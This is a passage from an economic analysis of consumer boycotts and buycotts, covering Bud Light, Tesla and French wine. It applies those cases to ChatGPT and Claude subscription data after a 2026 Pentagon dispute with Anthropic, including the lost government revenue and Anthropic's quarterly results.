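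Fortune (2024) reported that Bud Light's share of US retail beer sales fell from more than 10% in February 2023 to 6.5% in the four weeks to 6 July 2024. About a third of its share was still missing 15 months into the boycott, much the same proportion as in the first few months. Beer sales were slowing across the industry, but that would lower Bud Light's share only if its sales slowed more than its competitors' did. The monthly persistence of this loss, as used in the earlier formula, was close to 1.

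Bud Light also had no influx of supporters to make up for the customers who left. The company's chief executive put out a statement that seemed to appeal to both sides and angered both, according to Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023).

### Tesla and a growing loss

The largest estimate concerns Tesla. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022, spent about $300 million supporting Republican candidates in 2024 and then led DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) used monthly vehicle registrations by county from March 2020 to April 2025 to test whether sales in Democratic counties diverged from those in Republican counties after the Twitter purchase.

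An ordinary difference-in-differences comparison failed because Democratic counties had already been adopting Teslas faster than other counties. Gillingham and colleagues tried two other methods. One assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line, and it gives an estimated loss of 1.02 million Tesla sales by April 2025. The other compares Teslas with other electric and hybrid vehicles in the same counties, and it gives an estimated loss of 1.26 million. These losses equal 67% and 83% of the cars Tesla actually sold in the period.

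The effect grew over time, and by the first quarter of 2025, Tesla's monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without it. Nearly every lost sale went to another electric or hybrid vehicle.

Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reported that industry analysts were sceptical of these numbers. The study implies that Tesla would have sold roughly a million cars a year in the US without Musk's political activity, but its US sales peaked at around 671,000 in 2023. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built that many cars.

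It is harder to establish whether enough people wanted that many Teslas. The comparison with other vehicles assumes that, without Musk, Democrats and Republicans would have changed their preference for Tesla over its competitors in the same way. But competition in electric cars was increasing in these years, and if Democratic counties took to the new models faster for reasons unrelated to Musk, the study would overstate his effect. The study also has to make an assumption about how Republicans reacted to him. Gillingham and colleagues checked this with a survey and found that Republicans' reaction could change the estimate by only 5 to 8%.

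The direction of the effect on Tesla sales is much better established than its size. Sales levelled off and began to fall in the most Democratic fifth of counties, while they kept rising slowly in Republican counties. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025.

The evidence on Target, the American retailer, is weaker. Target cut back its diversity programmes in January 2025, and activists organised a boycott. Its comparable sales, which leave out newly opened shops, fell 3.8% in the first quarter. The company listed the reaction to the cutbacks among the causes, along with tariffs and low consumer confidence. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

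### Did Americans boycott French wine?

In early 2003 France opposed the US plan to invade Iraq, and American politicians and broadcasters called for a boycott of French wine. Two teams of economists studied supermarket sales and reached opposite conclusions.

Chavis and Leslie (2006), in *Consumer Boycotts*, studied weekly wine sales in Boston, Houston, Los Angeles and San Diego. Their simplest test compared how sales of French and other wines in the first eight weeks after the invasion of Iraq had changed from the same weeks in 2002. French wine sales were 8.8% lower than expected. They then used the timing of newspaper reports to estimate how the boycott grew and faded. They estimated that it reduced sales by 26% at its peak, nine weeks after the first reports, and by 13% on average over six months. They found no significant effect by eight months after the war began.

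Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, found no effect on sales. They used nationwide sales data for nearly 4,700 brands in four-week periods. The French share of supermarket wine revenue fell from 3.11% in the months before the boycott to 2.55% during it. But the fall disappeared once they accounted for the holiday peak between November and early January, when Americans buy a lot of French wine, especially champagne, and for the market share French wine had already been losing in the United States for some time.

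The teams disagreed partly because they dated the boycott differently. Chavis and Leslie's simplest test started with the invasion in mid-March. Ashenfelter and colleagues started in late January, because newspapers were writing about a boycott by mid-February. Sales in the first four weeks after their start date were higher than expected, perhaps because opponents of the war were buying French wine in protest. Including those weeks cancels out the weaker sales in April and May. When Ashenfelter and colleagues used the later dates with national totals, they also found a significant fall, even after allowing for holidays and the trend. The fall was not significant when they analysed individual brands.

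They also disagreed about how to treat brands that sold nothing in some weeks. Chavis and Leslie left these out of some tests because a shop might not have stocked them. Ashenfelter and colleagues kept them in because customers might have refused to buy them, and found that the number of French brands with zero sales did not rise during the boycott. Finally, the four cities studied may not represent the whole country.

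The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ashenfelter and colleagues' main estimate of the change in the quantity of each brand sold is almost exactly zero, but its 95% margin of error runs from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 12%. Chavis and Leslie's 8.8% fits inside that range. Ashenfelter and colleagues also did not test the version that produced the 13% figure, and their data stop in May 2003, so the data do not cover the summer.

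A third study suggests that some shoppers did react. In *French Roast*, Pandya and Venkatesan (2016) found that American supermarket brands that merely sound French lost market share during the dispute. They compared each week of 2003 with the same week of 2002 in 1,110 supermarkets, according to the University of Virginia's *Study Tracks U.S. Boycott of French-Sounding Products During 2003 Iraq War*. This comparison avoids the holiday problem but does not rule out a trend that had already begun. A modest boycott that faded within the year, alongside some supportive buying, seems more likely than no boycott.

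### The boycotts nobody studies

Researchers chose to study Bud Light and Tesla because their sales seemed to have changed dramatically. Chavis and Leslie cite an estimate that about 40% of the 50 largest American companies may face a boycott at any time. Most boycotts are probably never studied, and studies that find no effect are harder to publish. A reader who knows only the famous cases will therefore overestimate how much a typical boycott changes sales.

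A successful boycott can also be mistaken for a failure if it is judged only by how many weeks of sales the company lost. Some boycotts end quickly because the company gives in, as Shell did over the Brent Spar.

The best way to address this problem is to study many cases at once. Conway and Boxell (2026) did this in *Consuming Values*, using transactions from a large payment-card company that cover about a fifth of US consumer spending. A University of Chicago research brief on the study (BFI, 2026) counts 116 occasions on which companies took a position on a controversial issue such as racial justice or reproductive rights. Conway and Boxell compared each company's sales with a weighted combination of thousands of other companies' sales, chosen to closely match the company's own sales before the controversy. They inferred cardholders' views from donations to political and charitable groups.

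Customers who agreed most with a company's position spent 19% more there in the following month, and those who disagreed most spent 12% less. Both reactions weakened over time, but Conway and Boxell still detected them a year later. This is the best evidence that supportive buying can last much longer than it did at Goya.

The company's revenue changes only by the difference between these reactions, which is much smaller. Total revenue rose by about 3% in the month after the event. *Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that the average effect on revenue in later months was slightly positive but not statistically significant. Supporters and opponents can therefore both remember for a year, even if the company sees no clear change in total sales after a few weeks. The result for any one company depends on how many of its customers are on each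 side.

All of these percentages are for a controversy that a quarter of consumers had heard about, which would make it the fourth best known in the data. If the effect is proportional to awareness, as Conway and Boxell assume, a position that only 5% of people had heard about would raise revenue by 0.6%. The sample also has some bias towards famous cases, because they found many of the events by looking for jumps in Google searches and news coverage. But they did not pick events because sales had moved, which would have been a more serious bias.

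Studies disagree about whether support or opposition has the stronger effect. Conway and Boxell describe one that used smartphone locations to count visits to Walmart after the retailer backed stricter gun control. Visits rose in sympathetic counties and fell in hostile ones, and the net effect was negative, the opposite of the Goya result.

### Why posts and pledges predict sales badly

Goya's sales rose even though social media carried 75% more discussion of the boycott than of the buycott. News outlets ran more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, and only 18 of them mentioned the buycott. Unanue claimed that sales rose 1,000%, about 45 times the increase that researchers found.

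The French wine boycott shows that business people can be unreliable judges of their own trade. In April 2003 American importers told the *Washington Post* that sales had dropped sharply over the previous two months. But Ashenfelter and colleagues found that the value of French wine entering the country was 43% higher in March than a year earlier, and 26% higher in April. Importers may have ordered some of that wine before the dispute, so these figures are weak evidence of what shoppers did.

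Surveys can understate or overstate how much a controversy hurts a company. In the summer of 2023, Deutsche Bank found that the share of beer drinkers who were no longer willing to buy Bud Light had fallen from 21% to 19% in a month. According to Fortune (2023), the bank was confident that the trend was real and predicted that sales would bounce back in the coming months. By the end of the year, sales were down more than they had been in spring. Conway and Boxell review two survey-based studies that found controversial positions hurt companies on average, but their own card data show a small average gain.

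The mismatch between what people say and what they buy has several causes. Posting takes almost no effort, and many of the people who post were never customers. Others intend to follow through but buy out of habit or find the alternative worse. Someone who tells a survey that they are willing to buy Bud Light again may still choose Coors because they now like it, or their shop may have stopped stocking Bud Light.

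Pledges to boycott AI companies are even harder to interpret because free users can sign them, as with the 2026 QuitGPT campaign's pledge to leave ChatGPT, without reducing subscription revenue. Cancellations by paying subscribers are a much better measure, especially alongside a count of those who later resubscribed.

Online attention can still help a campaign get what it asked for, even if sales data show no effect. Bronnenberg and Dubé note that activists may want bad publicity for a company more than lower sales, and that media coverage may put more pressure on its managers.

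### What makes a change last

The table compares a handful of cases on five conditions that probably affect whether a change in sales lasts. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so any explanation relies on comparing cases that differ in many ways.

| Case | Close substitutes | Others can see what you use | Overlap between protesters and core customers | New triggers | How a customer stops |
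|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goya, 2020 | Yes for beans, less so for seasonings | Rarely | Large in principle, but most kept buying | Few | Picks up another can |
| French wine, 2003 | Yes for many bottles | At dinners and as gifts | Unclear | Several over about three months | Picks up another bottle |
| Bud Light, 2023 | Yes | Often, especially in bars | Partial | Several in the first months | Orders another beer |
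| Tesla, 2022–25 | Yes, and increasing | Yes | Large | Many over more than two years | Chooses another car next time |
| Paid AI chatbots | Yes for everyday tasks | Rarely | Probably large for ChatGPT | Several in 2026 | Cancels before the next payment |

Close substitutes make it easy to leave a brand. Shoppers were more willing to give up Goya's beans, which many brands sell, than its Adobo seasoning. Of the loyal Bud Light customers who moved most of their spending elsewhere, 61% went to Coors or Miller, beers that taste much the same. These customers have no strong reason to return, so they may stay away without further effort or anger.

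The main AI chatbots are also close substitutes for one another when the task is drafting an email or summarising a document. But unlike light beers, they keep improving, so a new release may tempt back people who switched on principle. Customers with months of saved conversations, or with software built around one model, have more to lose by switching, so they are less likely to move in either direction.

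The evidence is mixed on whether boycotts and supportive buying have more effect when other people can see the product. Tuchman, one of the Goya researchers, expects larger or longer effects for products used in public, such as clothes and cars, because "no one knows what brand of beans your family buys". In the Bud Light survey, people who mostly drank with others were more likely to have stopped buying the beer than those who drank in private. But Hou, who studies chief executives' political statements, told the University of Virginia's Darden business school that customers' ideology mattered more than showing their values in public. Most people use a chatbot alone. They can post a screenshot of a cancelled subscription, but other people are unlikely to notice if they later renew it.

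A boycott can reduce sales only if the people who join it were buying the product. Tesla was particularly vulnerable because Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to buy its cars. Goya also looked vulnerable because its sales were more concentrated in Democratic areas than those of any of 300 leading grocery brands, but its regular customers were too attached to it to leave. By 2026, ChatGPT had so many users that they probably included a large share of the people angry with OpenAI. Claude had a smaller consumer base, which gave Anthropic more potential new customers. The buycott brought Goya new customers too, but they were the first to leave.

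Tesla seems to differ from the cases that faded because Musk kept giving people new reasons to object. The estimated loss grew faster in late 2024, when he became closely associated with Trump's campaign. Bud Light's owner prolonged the story by responding publicly and putting the managers responsible on leave. News coverage of the French boycott faded much sooner. Ashenfelter and colleagues counted 80 articles about it in major American newspapers in March 2003 and only 10 in June.

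The Pentagon dispute produced news for most of 2026, from the February ultimatum to the October rehearing petition. But fewer people probably hear about a ruling on procurement law than about a presidential order. Most of these events also concerned Anthropic's fight with the government, so they reminded Anthropic's supporters why they had joined but gave former ChatGPT users little new reason to avoid OpenAI.

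Bud Light also lost sales because, once demand fell, bars removed its taps and shops gave its space to other beers. Losing shelf space may also have reduced sales of French products in Denmark, where people boycotted them in 1995 over nuclear tests. Shops joined the boycott by taking the products off their shelves, and Ashenfelter and colleagues cite research that found possible effects on wine sales as late as 1998. A chatbot has no taps or shelf space to lose, so customers who leave ChatGPT do not make it harder for others to find on a phone. A fall in app store rankings could have a similar effect, but probably a weaker one because almost everybody already knows ChatGPT.

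Subscriptions may be the most important difference between the Goya and Claude cases. Goya's supporters could make their point by buying one can of beans and then had to decide again on the next shopping trip, while Claude supporters who subscribe keep paying every month until they cancel. Automatic renewal therefore helps a buycott, and new subscribers' payments will probably last longer than Goya's three weeks. In a boycott, renewal helps the target until customers cancel, but after that the need to sign up again makes them harder to win back.

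There is little direct evidence on subscriptions. Tuchman has published data showing that Spotify's subscriber base kept growing despite a boycott. That rules out a mass departure, but Spotify might have grown faster without the boycott.

A flat price also limits how much more existing supporters can spend. The sympathetic customers in Conway and Boxell's study could spend 19% more at a shop by buying a few extra things, but someone on a $20 plan can spend more only by moving to a much more expensive one. Most of the extra money therefore has to come from new subscribers, some of whom will keep paying only because they forgot to cancel.

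## What did ChatGPT and Claude users do after the dispute, and did it last?

Consumers reacted to the Pentagon dispute within hours. Sensor Tower, which estimates mobile app use, tracked the reaction day by day, and banks and data firms later tracked Americans' purchases. These records clearly show a rush to Claude at the end of February 2026, but they are much less clear about how much effect it still had by the summer.

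### A weekend of large percentages

On Saturday 28 February, the day after the orders against Anthropic, US users deleted the ChatGPT app 295% more often than on Friday. New US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13%, and one-star reviews in Apple's App Store rose by 775%. These estimates come from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), which Sensor Tower published in early March. Claude reached first place in the US App Store that Saturday, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Anthropic counted more than a million sign-ups a day that week.

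Each percentage compares one day with the day before, so a small increase can look large if the starting number was low. ChatGPT received just over 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday 2 March, 480% more than on Sunday, and Sunday's total was double Saturday's. The 775% rise on Saturday was therefore an increase from about 50 reviews to about 430.

The 13% drop in ChatGPT's US downloads also followed a 14% rise on Friday, so it only took them back to roughly Thursday's level. After another 5% fall on Sunday, they were about 6% below that level.

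Lee gives no count of uninstalls, so the percentage increases don't show what share of its users ChatGPT lost. Suppose, for illustration, that one US user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day. A 295% rise would bring that to about four in 1,000. Daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days, so ChatGPT would have lost an extra eight users in 1,000 over those four days, or 0.8%. If one user in 100 normally deleted the app each day, the extra loss would be 8%.

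The number of people who open the app is a better guide. ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but some of that was probably the usual weekend decline. Compared with the previous week, they were down 2%. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on Monday. Deleting an app also does not cancel a subscription, and some people who removed ChatGPT from their phones may have kept using the website.

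Claude's gains were much larger relative to its size. Its US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, more than doubling over the two days. Daily users rose by about 27% over three days. In-app subscription revenue rose by 60% in two days, which is the most informative number from the first week because it measures spending.

ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* put ChatGPT's daily mobile users at 250.5 million worldwide, which implies about 4 million for Claude. At that ratio, if 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users switched to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would grow by 60%. Switching can therefore transform Anthropic's consumer business while barely affecting OpenAI's.

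### QuitGPT's followers and OpenAI's customers

Some of the people leaving ChatGPT had reasons other than the dispute. The QuitGPT campaign had begun earlier, partly over a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump super PAC, a group that can raise unlimited money for political campaigning. People were still citing the donation when OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

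The deal brought the campaign a larger audience. Its Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers, according to its operator, and a Reddit post with the words "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" received 30,000 upvotes. But followers, upvotes and the campaign's pledges reduced OpenAI's subscription revenue only if paying customers canceled.

Payment records can count those cancellations, but they cannot separate the ones over the donation from the ones over the Pentagon deal.

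### Spring and summer

By late March, Claude had a record number of paying subscribers in a sample of about 28 million US consumers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*. The data firm Indagari analysed the consumers' card payments for TechCrunch, and the sample excluded free users and business customers. Anthropic had not disclosed how many consumers used Claude, and outside estimates ranged from 18 million to 30 million. The record is weak evidence of the dispute's effect, because a service that grows every month also sets a record every month.

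In *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI*, Frommer reports data from Consumer Edge, another firm that tracks US card payments. OpenAI had around five times as many paid accounts as Anthropic in March. But the average Anthropic customer spent $63 that month and the average OpenAI customer $22, so Anthropic's consumer revenue in the sample was nearly half of OpenAI's. Frommer attributes the higher spending to more people buying Claude plans at $100 or $200 a month, or paying for extra usage.

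This makes it harder to estimate how much revenue the dispute brought Anthropic. If the new customers had been typical of Claude's, each would have brought in about three times the $20 a month assumed in the hypothetical example of a company that refuses a government. But people who spend $100 a month on Claude probably use it heavily for work, while those who joined to support Anthropic are more likely to have bought the cheapest plan or used Claude for free.

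The market research firm YipitData followed people for longer in *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*. It used email receipts to check how many of 43,296 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025 were still paying on 30 June 2026. Of those who had paid only for ChatGPT, 80.4% still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude. Of the people who had been paying for both, 24.7% kept only Claude, 5.0% kept only ChatGPT, and about two-thirds kept both.

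These customers clearly preferred Claude when they had to choose, but they had started paying for it before the orders of February, and they made up less than 6% of the panel. If the dispute explained the whole gap in retention between the two groups, OpenAI would have lost about 0.4% of the subscribers YipitData followed. The true loss could be higher, because some people who paid only for ChatGPT may also have left over the Pentagon deal. About a fifth of all ChatGPT-only subscribers stopped paying, but without the same figure for an earlier half-year, nobody can tell whether that was unusual. YipitData may also have missed some direct cancellations, which would make ChatGPT's retention look better than it was.

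In June, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell below 50% for the first time (Hale, 2026). It still had more than a billion monthly users, and Hale named Google's Gemini as the service consumers were increasingly choosing. Google had no visible part in the February dispute, so switching to Gemini is weak evidence of support for Anthropic's use commitments.

A company can lose market share while gaining users if the market grows faster. OpenAI said at the end of September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with more than 800 million for ChatGPT a year earlier. The boycott may have slowed that growth, but it caused nothing comparable to Bud Light's lasting loss of a third of its sales.

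The autumn figures for Claude are less specific. PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) reported in October that 4.5% of US consumers paid for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. That figure combines all three services, so it doesn't show whether people who joined Claude in March were still paying.

### How long people keep paying for a chatbot

The most detailed evidence on paying customers comes from *Competition in Generative AI*, an October 2026 working paper by Egan, Russel and colleagues. They used anonymous records from Fiserv, a payments company, covering 174 million US consumers and 114 billion card transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. For the main analysis, they kept only the months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, so that the card was probably that person's main one. This left 82 million consumers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch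 providers as new models appear*). One of the four economists, Vincent Yao, is a paid consultant to Fiserv and has stated that the company did not direct the research.

In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers in the Fiserv records paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, the maker of Grok. OpenAI's share was 2.4% and Anthropic's was 0.5%, with some people paying for more than one service. The shares of households were similar in two banks' data, at about 3% for the Bank of America Institute and about 2% for PNC, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Nearly all the paying consumers in the Fiserv records were on plans costing $30 a month or less. Anthropic's average can still be $63 because its customers are a small part of the total and a few expensive plans can raise an average a lot.

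Anthropic's share of buyers tripled between January and April, according to Faisal (2026) in *Harvard Study*. Faisal also estimated that 2.9% of consumers is about 6 million people, so Anthropic's 0.5% would be about a million. If its customer numbers also tripled, roughly 700,000 of that million joined after January. At $20 a month each, they would bring in $14 million a month, about half the $30 million in the invented example, even counting people who joined for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon.

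The real total was higher than the card records show, because they cover only the United States. They may also miss subscriptions bought through Apple's and Google's app stores, which people who heard the news and downloaded Claude on their phones could easily have used.

Egan and colleagues estimate that 20% to 45% of customers, depending on the company, are still paying a year after they start. Faisal gives this share for first-time subscribers at several points in time. The last column of the table converts Anthropic's figures into the monthly persistence used earlier, which is the share of customers who remain from one month to the next.

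| Time since first payment | Still paying OpenAI | Still paying Anthropic | Anthropic's monthly persistence since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | About 65% | 0.65 |
| 3 months | 65% | About 50% | 0.88 |
| 6 months | 55% | About 40% | 0.93 |
| 12 months | About 45% | About 30% | 0.95 |

A third of Anthropic's new customers leave within a month, and the rest leave at a declining rate. The invented example had a break-even point of 0.93 in every month. If the extra subscribers in that example left at Anthropic's usual pace, and after the first year kept leaving at the rate of the last six months, their payments would be worth about $150 million today. That is less than the $190 million in profit that the company gave up by refusing. If they left at OpenAI's pace, their payments would be worth about $245 million, and the refusal would pay for itself.

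The twelve-month figures include none of the people who joined Claude because of the dispute, since anyone who first paid in March 2026 had been a customer for less than two months when the data ended. These customers may stay longer than usual, because their reason for paying does not depend on Claude being the best model, or they may leave sooner, if they subscribed to make a point and have little use for a chatbot. The precedent from Goya is discouraging, because its new customers were the first to drop the brand.

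Observers disagree about whether these retention rates are low. In the same Fiserv data, Netflix and Spotify keep around 70% of subscribers for a year. But PNC found that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier" and lasted seven months on average, which its economists took as a sign that people kept getting value from them. That average is consistent with the Fiserv data. If customers left at a constant rate and stayed for seven months on average, half would be gone in four or five months, which is between Anthropic's rate and OpenAI's. Even Anthropic's decline was much slower than Goya's.

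### What makes subscribers switch

Customers regularly switch companies when a new model comes out. In the month when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, the share of users who switch to it or renew rises by about 25%, and the rise is still 23% the following month. These estimates are from the working paper, as reported in Chinese by 凤凰网's *哈佛研究* (2026). People who moved to Claude on principle in March have had a new reason to leave with each OpenAI release since.

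Egan and colleagues also used the payment records to build a statistical model of consumer preferences, and found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI but have much weaker preferences for a particular provider. Somebody who values ChatGPT tends to value Claude as well. This would probably make it harder for a company to keep customers through its reputation, although the average could hide a small group who care a great deal about which provider they use. Almost all of the data predate the dispute, which gave many consumers their first widely publicised reason to see a moral difference between the two companies.

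Price matters far more to these customers. A 10% price increase would reduce demand by 46%, according to the same model. A company can charge customers this sensitive to price only a small premium, and Klein and Leffler's theory depends on that premium. Under a standard rule in economics, a company maximising its current profit keeps a margin equal to one divided by this sensitivity, here 1/4.6, or about 22% of the price. With that margin instead of the 50% assumed in the invented example, half of the extra revenue would have to last for more than two years to justify the refusal, rather than nine to ten months. AI companies have often put growth ahead of current profit, so the rule is only a rough guide to their margins.

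Multihoming, or paying for several services at once, makes switching harder to interpret. Jonathan Gropper, a lawyer who works on AI governance, says advanced users carry several subscriptions (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). These users can support Anthropic by subscribing to Claude while still paying for ChatGPT. That would help Anthropic replace lost government revenue but give OpenAI no reason to copy Anthropic's limits.

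Egan and colleagues found that using more than one chatbot service is common but has become less common as the services have grown more alike. If one chatbot can do nearly everything, a second subscription is mostly a waste of money. Supporters of Anthropic who also paid for ChatGPT would then have to choose between them, and their choice would show how much they value the use commitments when a competitor's model is better.

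### Other reasons for Claude to grow

Claude's consumer business was growing quickly before the February ultimatum. Consumer Edge's data show that spending on Claude began rising sharply around the end of 2025. PYMNTS Intelligence's *AI Becomes a Daily Habit* (2026), which surveyed 3,497 US adults between 6 and 30 January, found that the number of people using Claude for personal tasks had grown by 22% in a month. In Sensor Tower's US App Store rankings, Claude rose about 100 places before Hegseth and Amodei met, from 124th on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties on 22 February. But the last twenty places probably required many more downloads than the first hundred.

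Anthropic gave people several reasons to try Claude in those weeks. It released the first Claude 4.6 model in early February and advertised during the Super Bowl a few days later. Claude Code, its tool for writing software, was attracting people willing to pay for the expensive plans. Faisal and Nordqvist both link the growth in card payments to Anthropic with a model release. Anthropic had also recently let users import memories from another chatbot, which made it easier to leave ChatGPT for any reason.

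The whole market was also growing. The share of cardholders paying for at least one AI service roughly doubled in a year, according to Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*, and PNC's figure for households rose by about 155%. In Britain, researchers at Warwick and Imperial estimate from bank and card payments that one adult in 20 now pays for an AI tool, according to the University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge*. Claude was gaining quickly on ChatGPT there too. British consumers also read about the Pentagon, but they had less reason to see the dispute as their own government's doing.

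A rough calculation suggests that these trends explain only part of Claude's growth in paying customers. If Claude had kept growing by 22% a month, it would have had 1.8 times as many users in April as in January, but its share of paying customers tripled. The dispute, the new model and the advertising may together explain the substantial difference. But the 22% comes from a single month of survey answers about use rather than payment, and a small change in it would change the result a lot.

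The daily data are much stronger evidence that the dispute mattered. A model released in early February does not explain why Claude's downloads doubled on the last two days of the month, or why ChatGPT's one-star reviews multiplied at the same time. The direction of the changes also fits a reaction to the news, since ChatGPT's downloads fell on 28 February as Claude's and Gemini's rose. By contrast, *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a University of Maryland study of seven AI assistants between May 2023 and December 2025, found that major product launches tended to coincide with growth across the whole category and took few users from competitors.

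The dispute probably caused most of the jump that weekend, but it should not be credited with most of Claude's growth between January and April. The surveys and card data are not enough to determine how much of that growth it caused.

### What a sound comparison would need

To find out whether the support lasted, a researcher could compare people who first paid for Claude in the two weeks after 27 February with those who joined in the two weeks before and those who joined just after a later model release. Following each group for a year would show whether the dispute brought in customers who stay longer. The researcher could also compare ChatGPT cancellations in March with those in ordinary months, and subtract the people who later came back.

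Estimating how many people joined because of the dispute is harder, since some would have subscribed anyway. One approach would be to compare places with different politics, as Gillingham and colleagues did for Tesla. The Fiserv records include consumers' regions, so a similar comparison may be possible. But areas with many programmers tend to vote Democratic and also respond strongly to new models. A researcher would have to measure how the same areas responded to earlier Claude releases, when there was no dispute, and subtract any differences in those responses.

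Other chatbots are an imperfect comparison group because the dispute may have affected them too. Gemini's US downloads also rose by 9% that weekend, faster than their usual 2%, perhaps because some people who left ChatGPT switched to it. If so, treating Gemini as unaffected would understate how much Claude gained from the dispute and overstate how much of its rise came from general growth in AI.

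Some of the people who joined in March might have joined in May or June anyway. In that case, Anthropic gained only a few months of payments from each of them, even if they are still subscribers years later. Unusually slow growth after the rush would suggest this, although the next model release could easily hide the slowdown.

Payment data would still not explain why people stay. Researchers can ask them in surveys. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June about how they choose between services and how far they trust the providers. But people tend to overstate how much their principles affect their spending. The best evidence would link each person's answers to their payments, including purchases through the app stores. Anthropic and OpenAI could do most of this with their own billing records, which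 contain the date of every first payment, cancellation and return.

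## How much can a government take away, and what would replace it?

Consumer revenue would have to match what the government took away to make up for Anthropic's refusal, and that was somewhere between $150 million and several billion dollars a year, depending on which customers one counts.

The Pentagon's own spending is the smallest part of Anthropic's potential loss and the hardest to win back, because even Judge Lin agreed that the department may buy its AI elsewhere. The loss is larger if it includes the civilian agencies that dropped Claude on the president's orders, and it could grow much further if private customers pull back as a result.

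### What Anthropic's executives told the court

Three Anthropic executives estimated the damage in declarations for the March lawsuits, according to a Reuters summary carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public-sector sales, predicted that Anthropic would immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. The company had forecast more than $500 million of recurring revenue from the whole public sector in 2026, which Ramasamy warned could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defence contractors also cut ties.

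Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated the loss under two readings of the government's orders, according to The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. If customers thought the orders covered only Pentagon work, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. If they thought any dealings with Anthropic could lose them government contracts, defence contractors and similar firms might cut their spending on Claude by 50 to 100%. After allowing for how likely each customer was to take the broader view, Rao estimated that Anthropic could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

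These figures overlap, so adding them would double-count some revenue. The $150 million is part of the $500 million, and both are presumably part of Rao's billions. The figures also mix revenue Anthropic already had with revenue it hoped for. For example, a partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year dropped Claude from a project for the Food and Drug Administration, and Anthropic counted more than $100 million in lost future sales.

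Anthropic wrote the declarations to win an injunction, which requires evidence of harm that money could not later repair. The executives therefore had good reason to stress large, permanent losses, and Rao wrote that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse". But they were making formal statements to a court, and the government did not dispute that contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude. The $150 million is probably the most reliable estimate, since Anthropic knew its own Pentagon contracts. To estimate the billions, Rao had to guess how a large number of companies would interpret a post on X.

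Rao also worried about investors. Anthropic had earned a little over $5 billion since it began selling its models, and it had raised more than $60 billion from outside investors. One major investor told Rao that the Pentagon had asked several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. Rao feared that losing customers would drive away investors, which would then drive away more customers.

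This history also suggests that Anthropic could afford to refuse because investors' money covered the immediate risk, whatever consumers did afterwards. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that the company closed a $30 billion funding round on 12 February. That was 15 days before the Pentagon's deadline, and the round was 200 times the yearly revenue that Ramasamy expected to lose immediately.

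### What the government actually took

Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its own AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The share of workflows moved may not match the share of spending lost, but most of the $150 million was probably gone or about to go.

Civilian agencies acted within days of the president's post, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, had agreed in August 2025 to supply Claude to all three branches, but it immediately suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI platform. The Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude, Homeland Security prepared to block it with firewalls, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

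Some of this business may have returned after Lin's injunction in March. NASA had ended at least part of its access in the first days, but by April it was deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, according to news reports cited by the court. The National Security Agency was also deploying it, although the agency is part of the Pentagon. Anthropic offered some of its cybersecurity help to national security customers for free, so this use may have brought in little money.

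Hegseth's ban on contractors lasted 27 days before the injunction suspended it. Rao's largest estimate depended on many customers acting on the broad reading through the rest of 2026. That never happened, so the estimate was never tested.

### Who pays Anthropic?

Anthropic's October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), included accounts only through the end of June. Bloomberg had already reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called disappointing by the company's own standards. An amended filing on 2 November put the figure at $16.96 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

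| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | 132% | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $0.6 billion |

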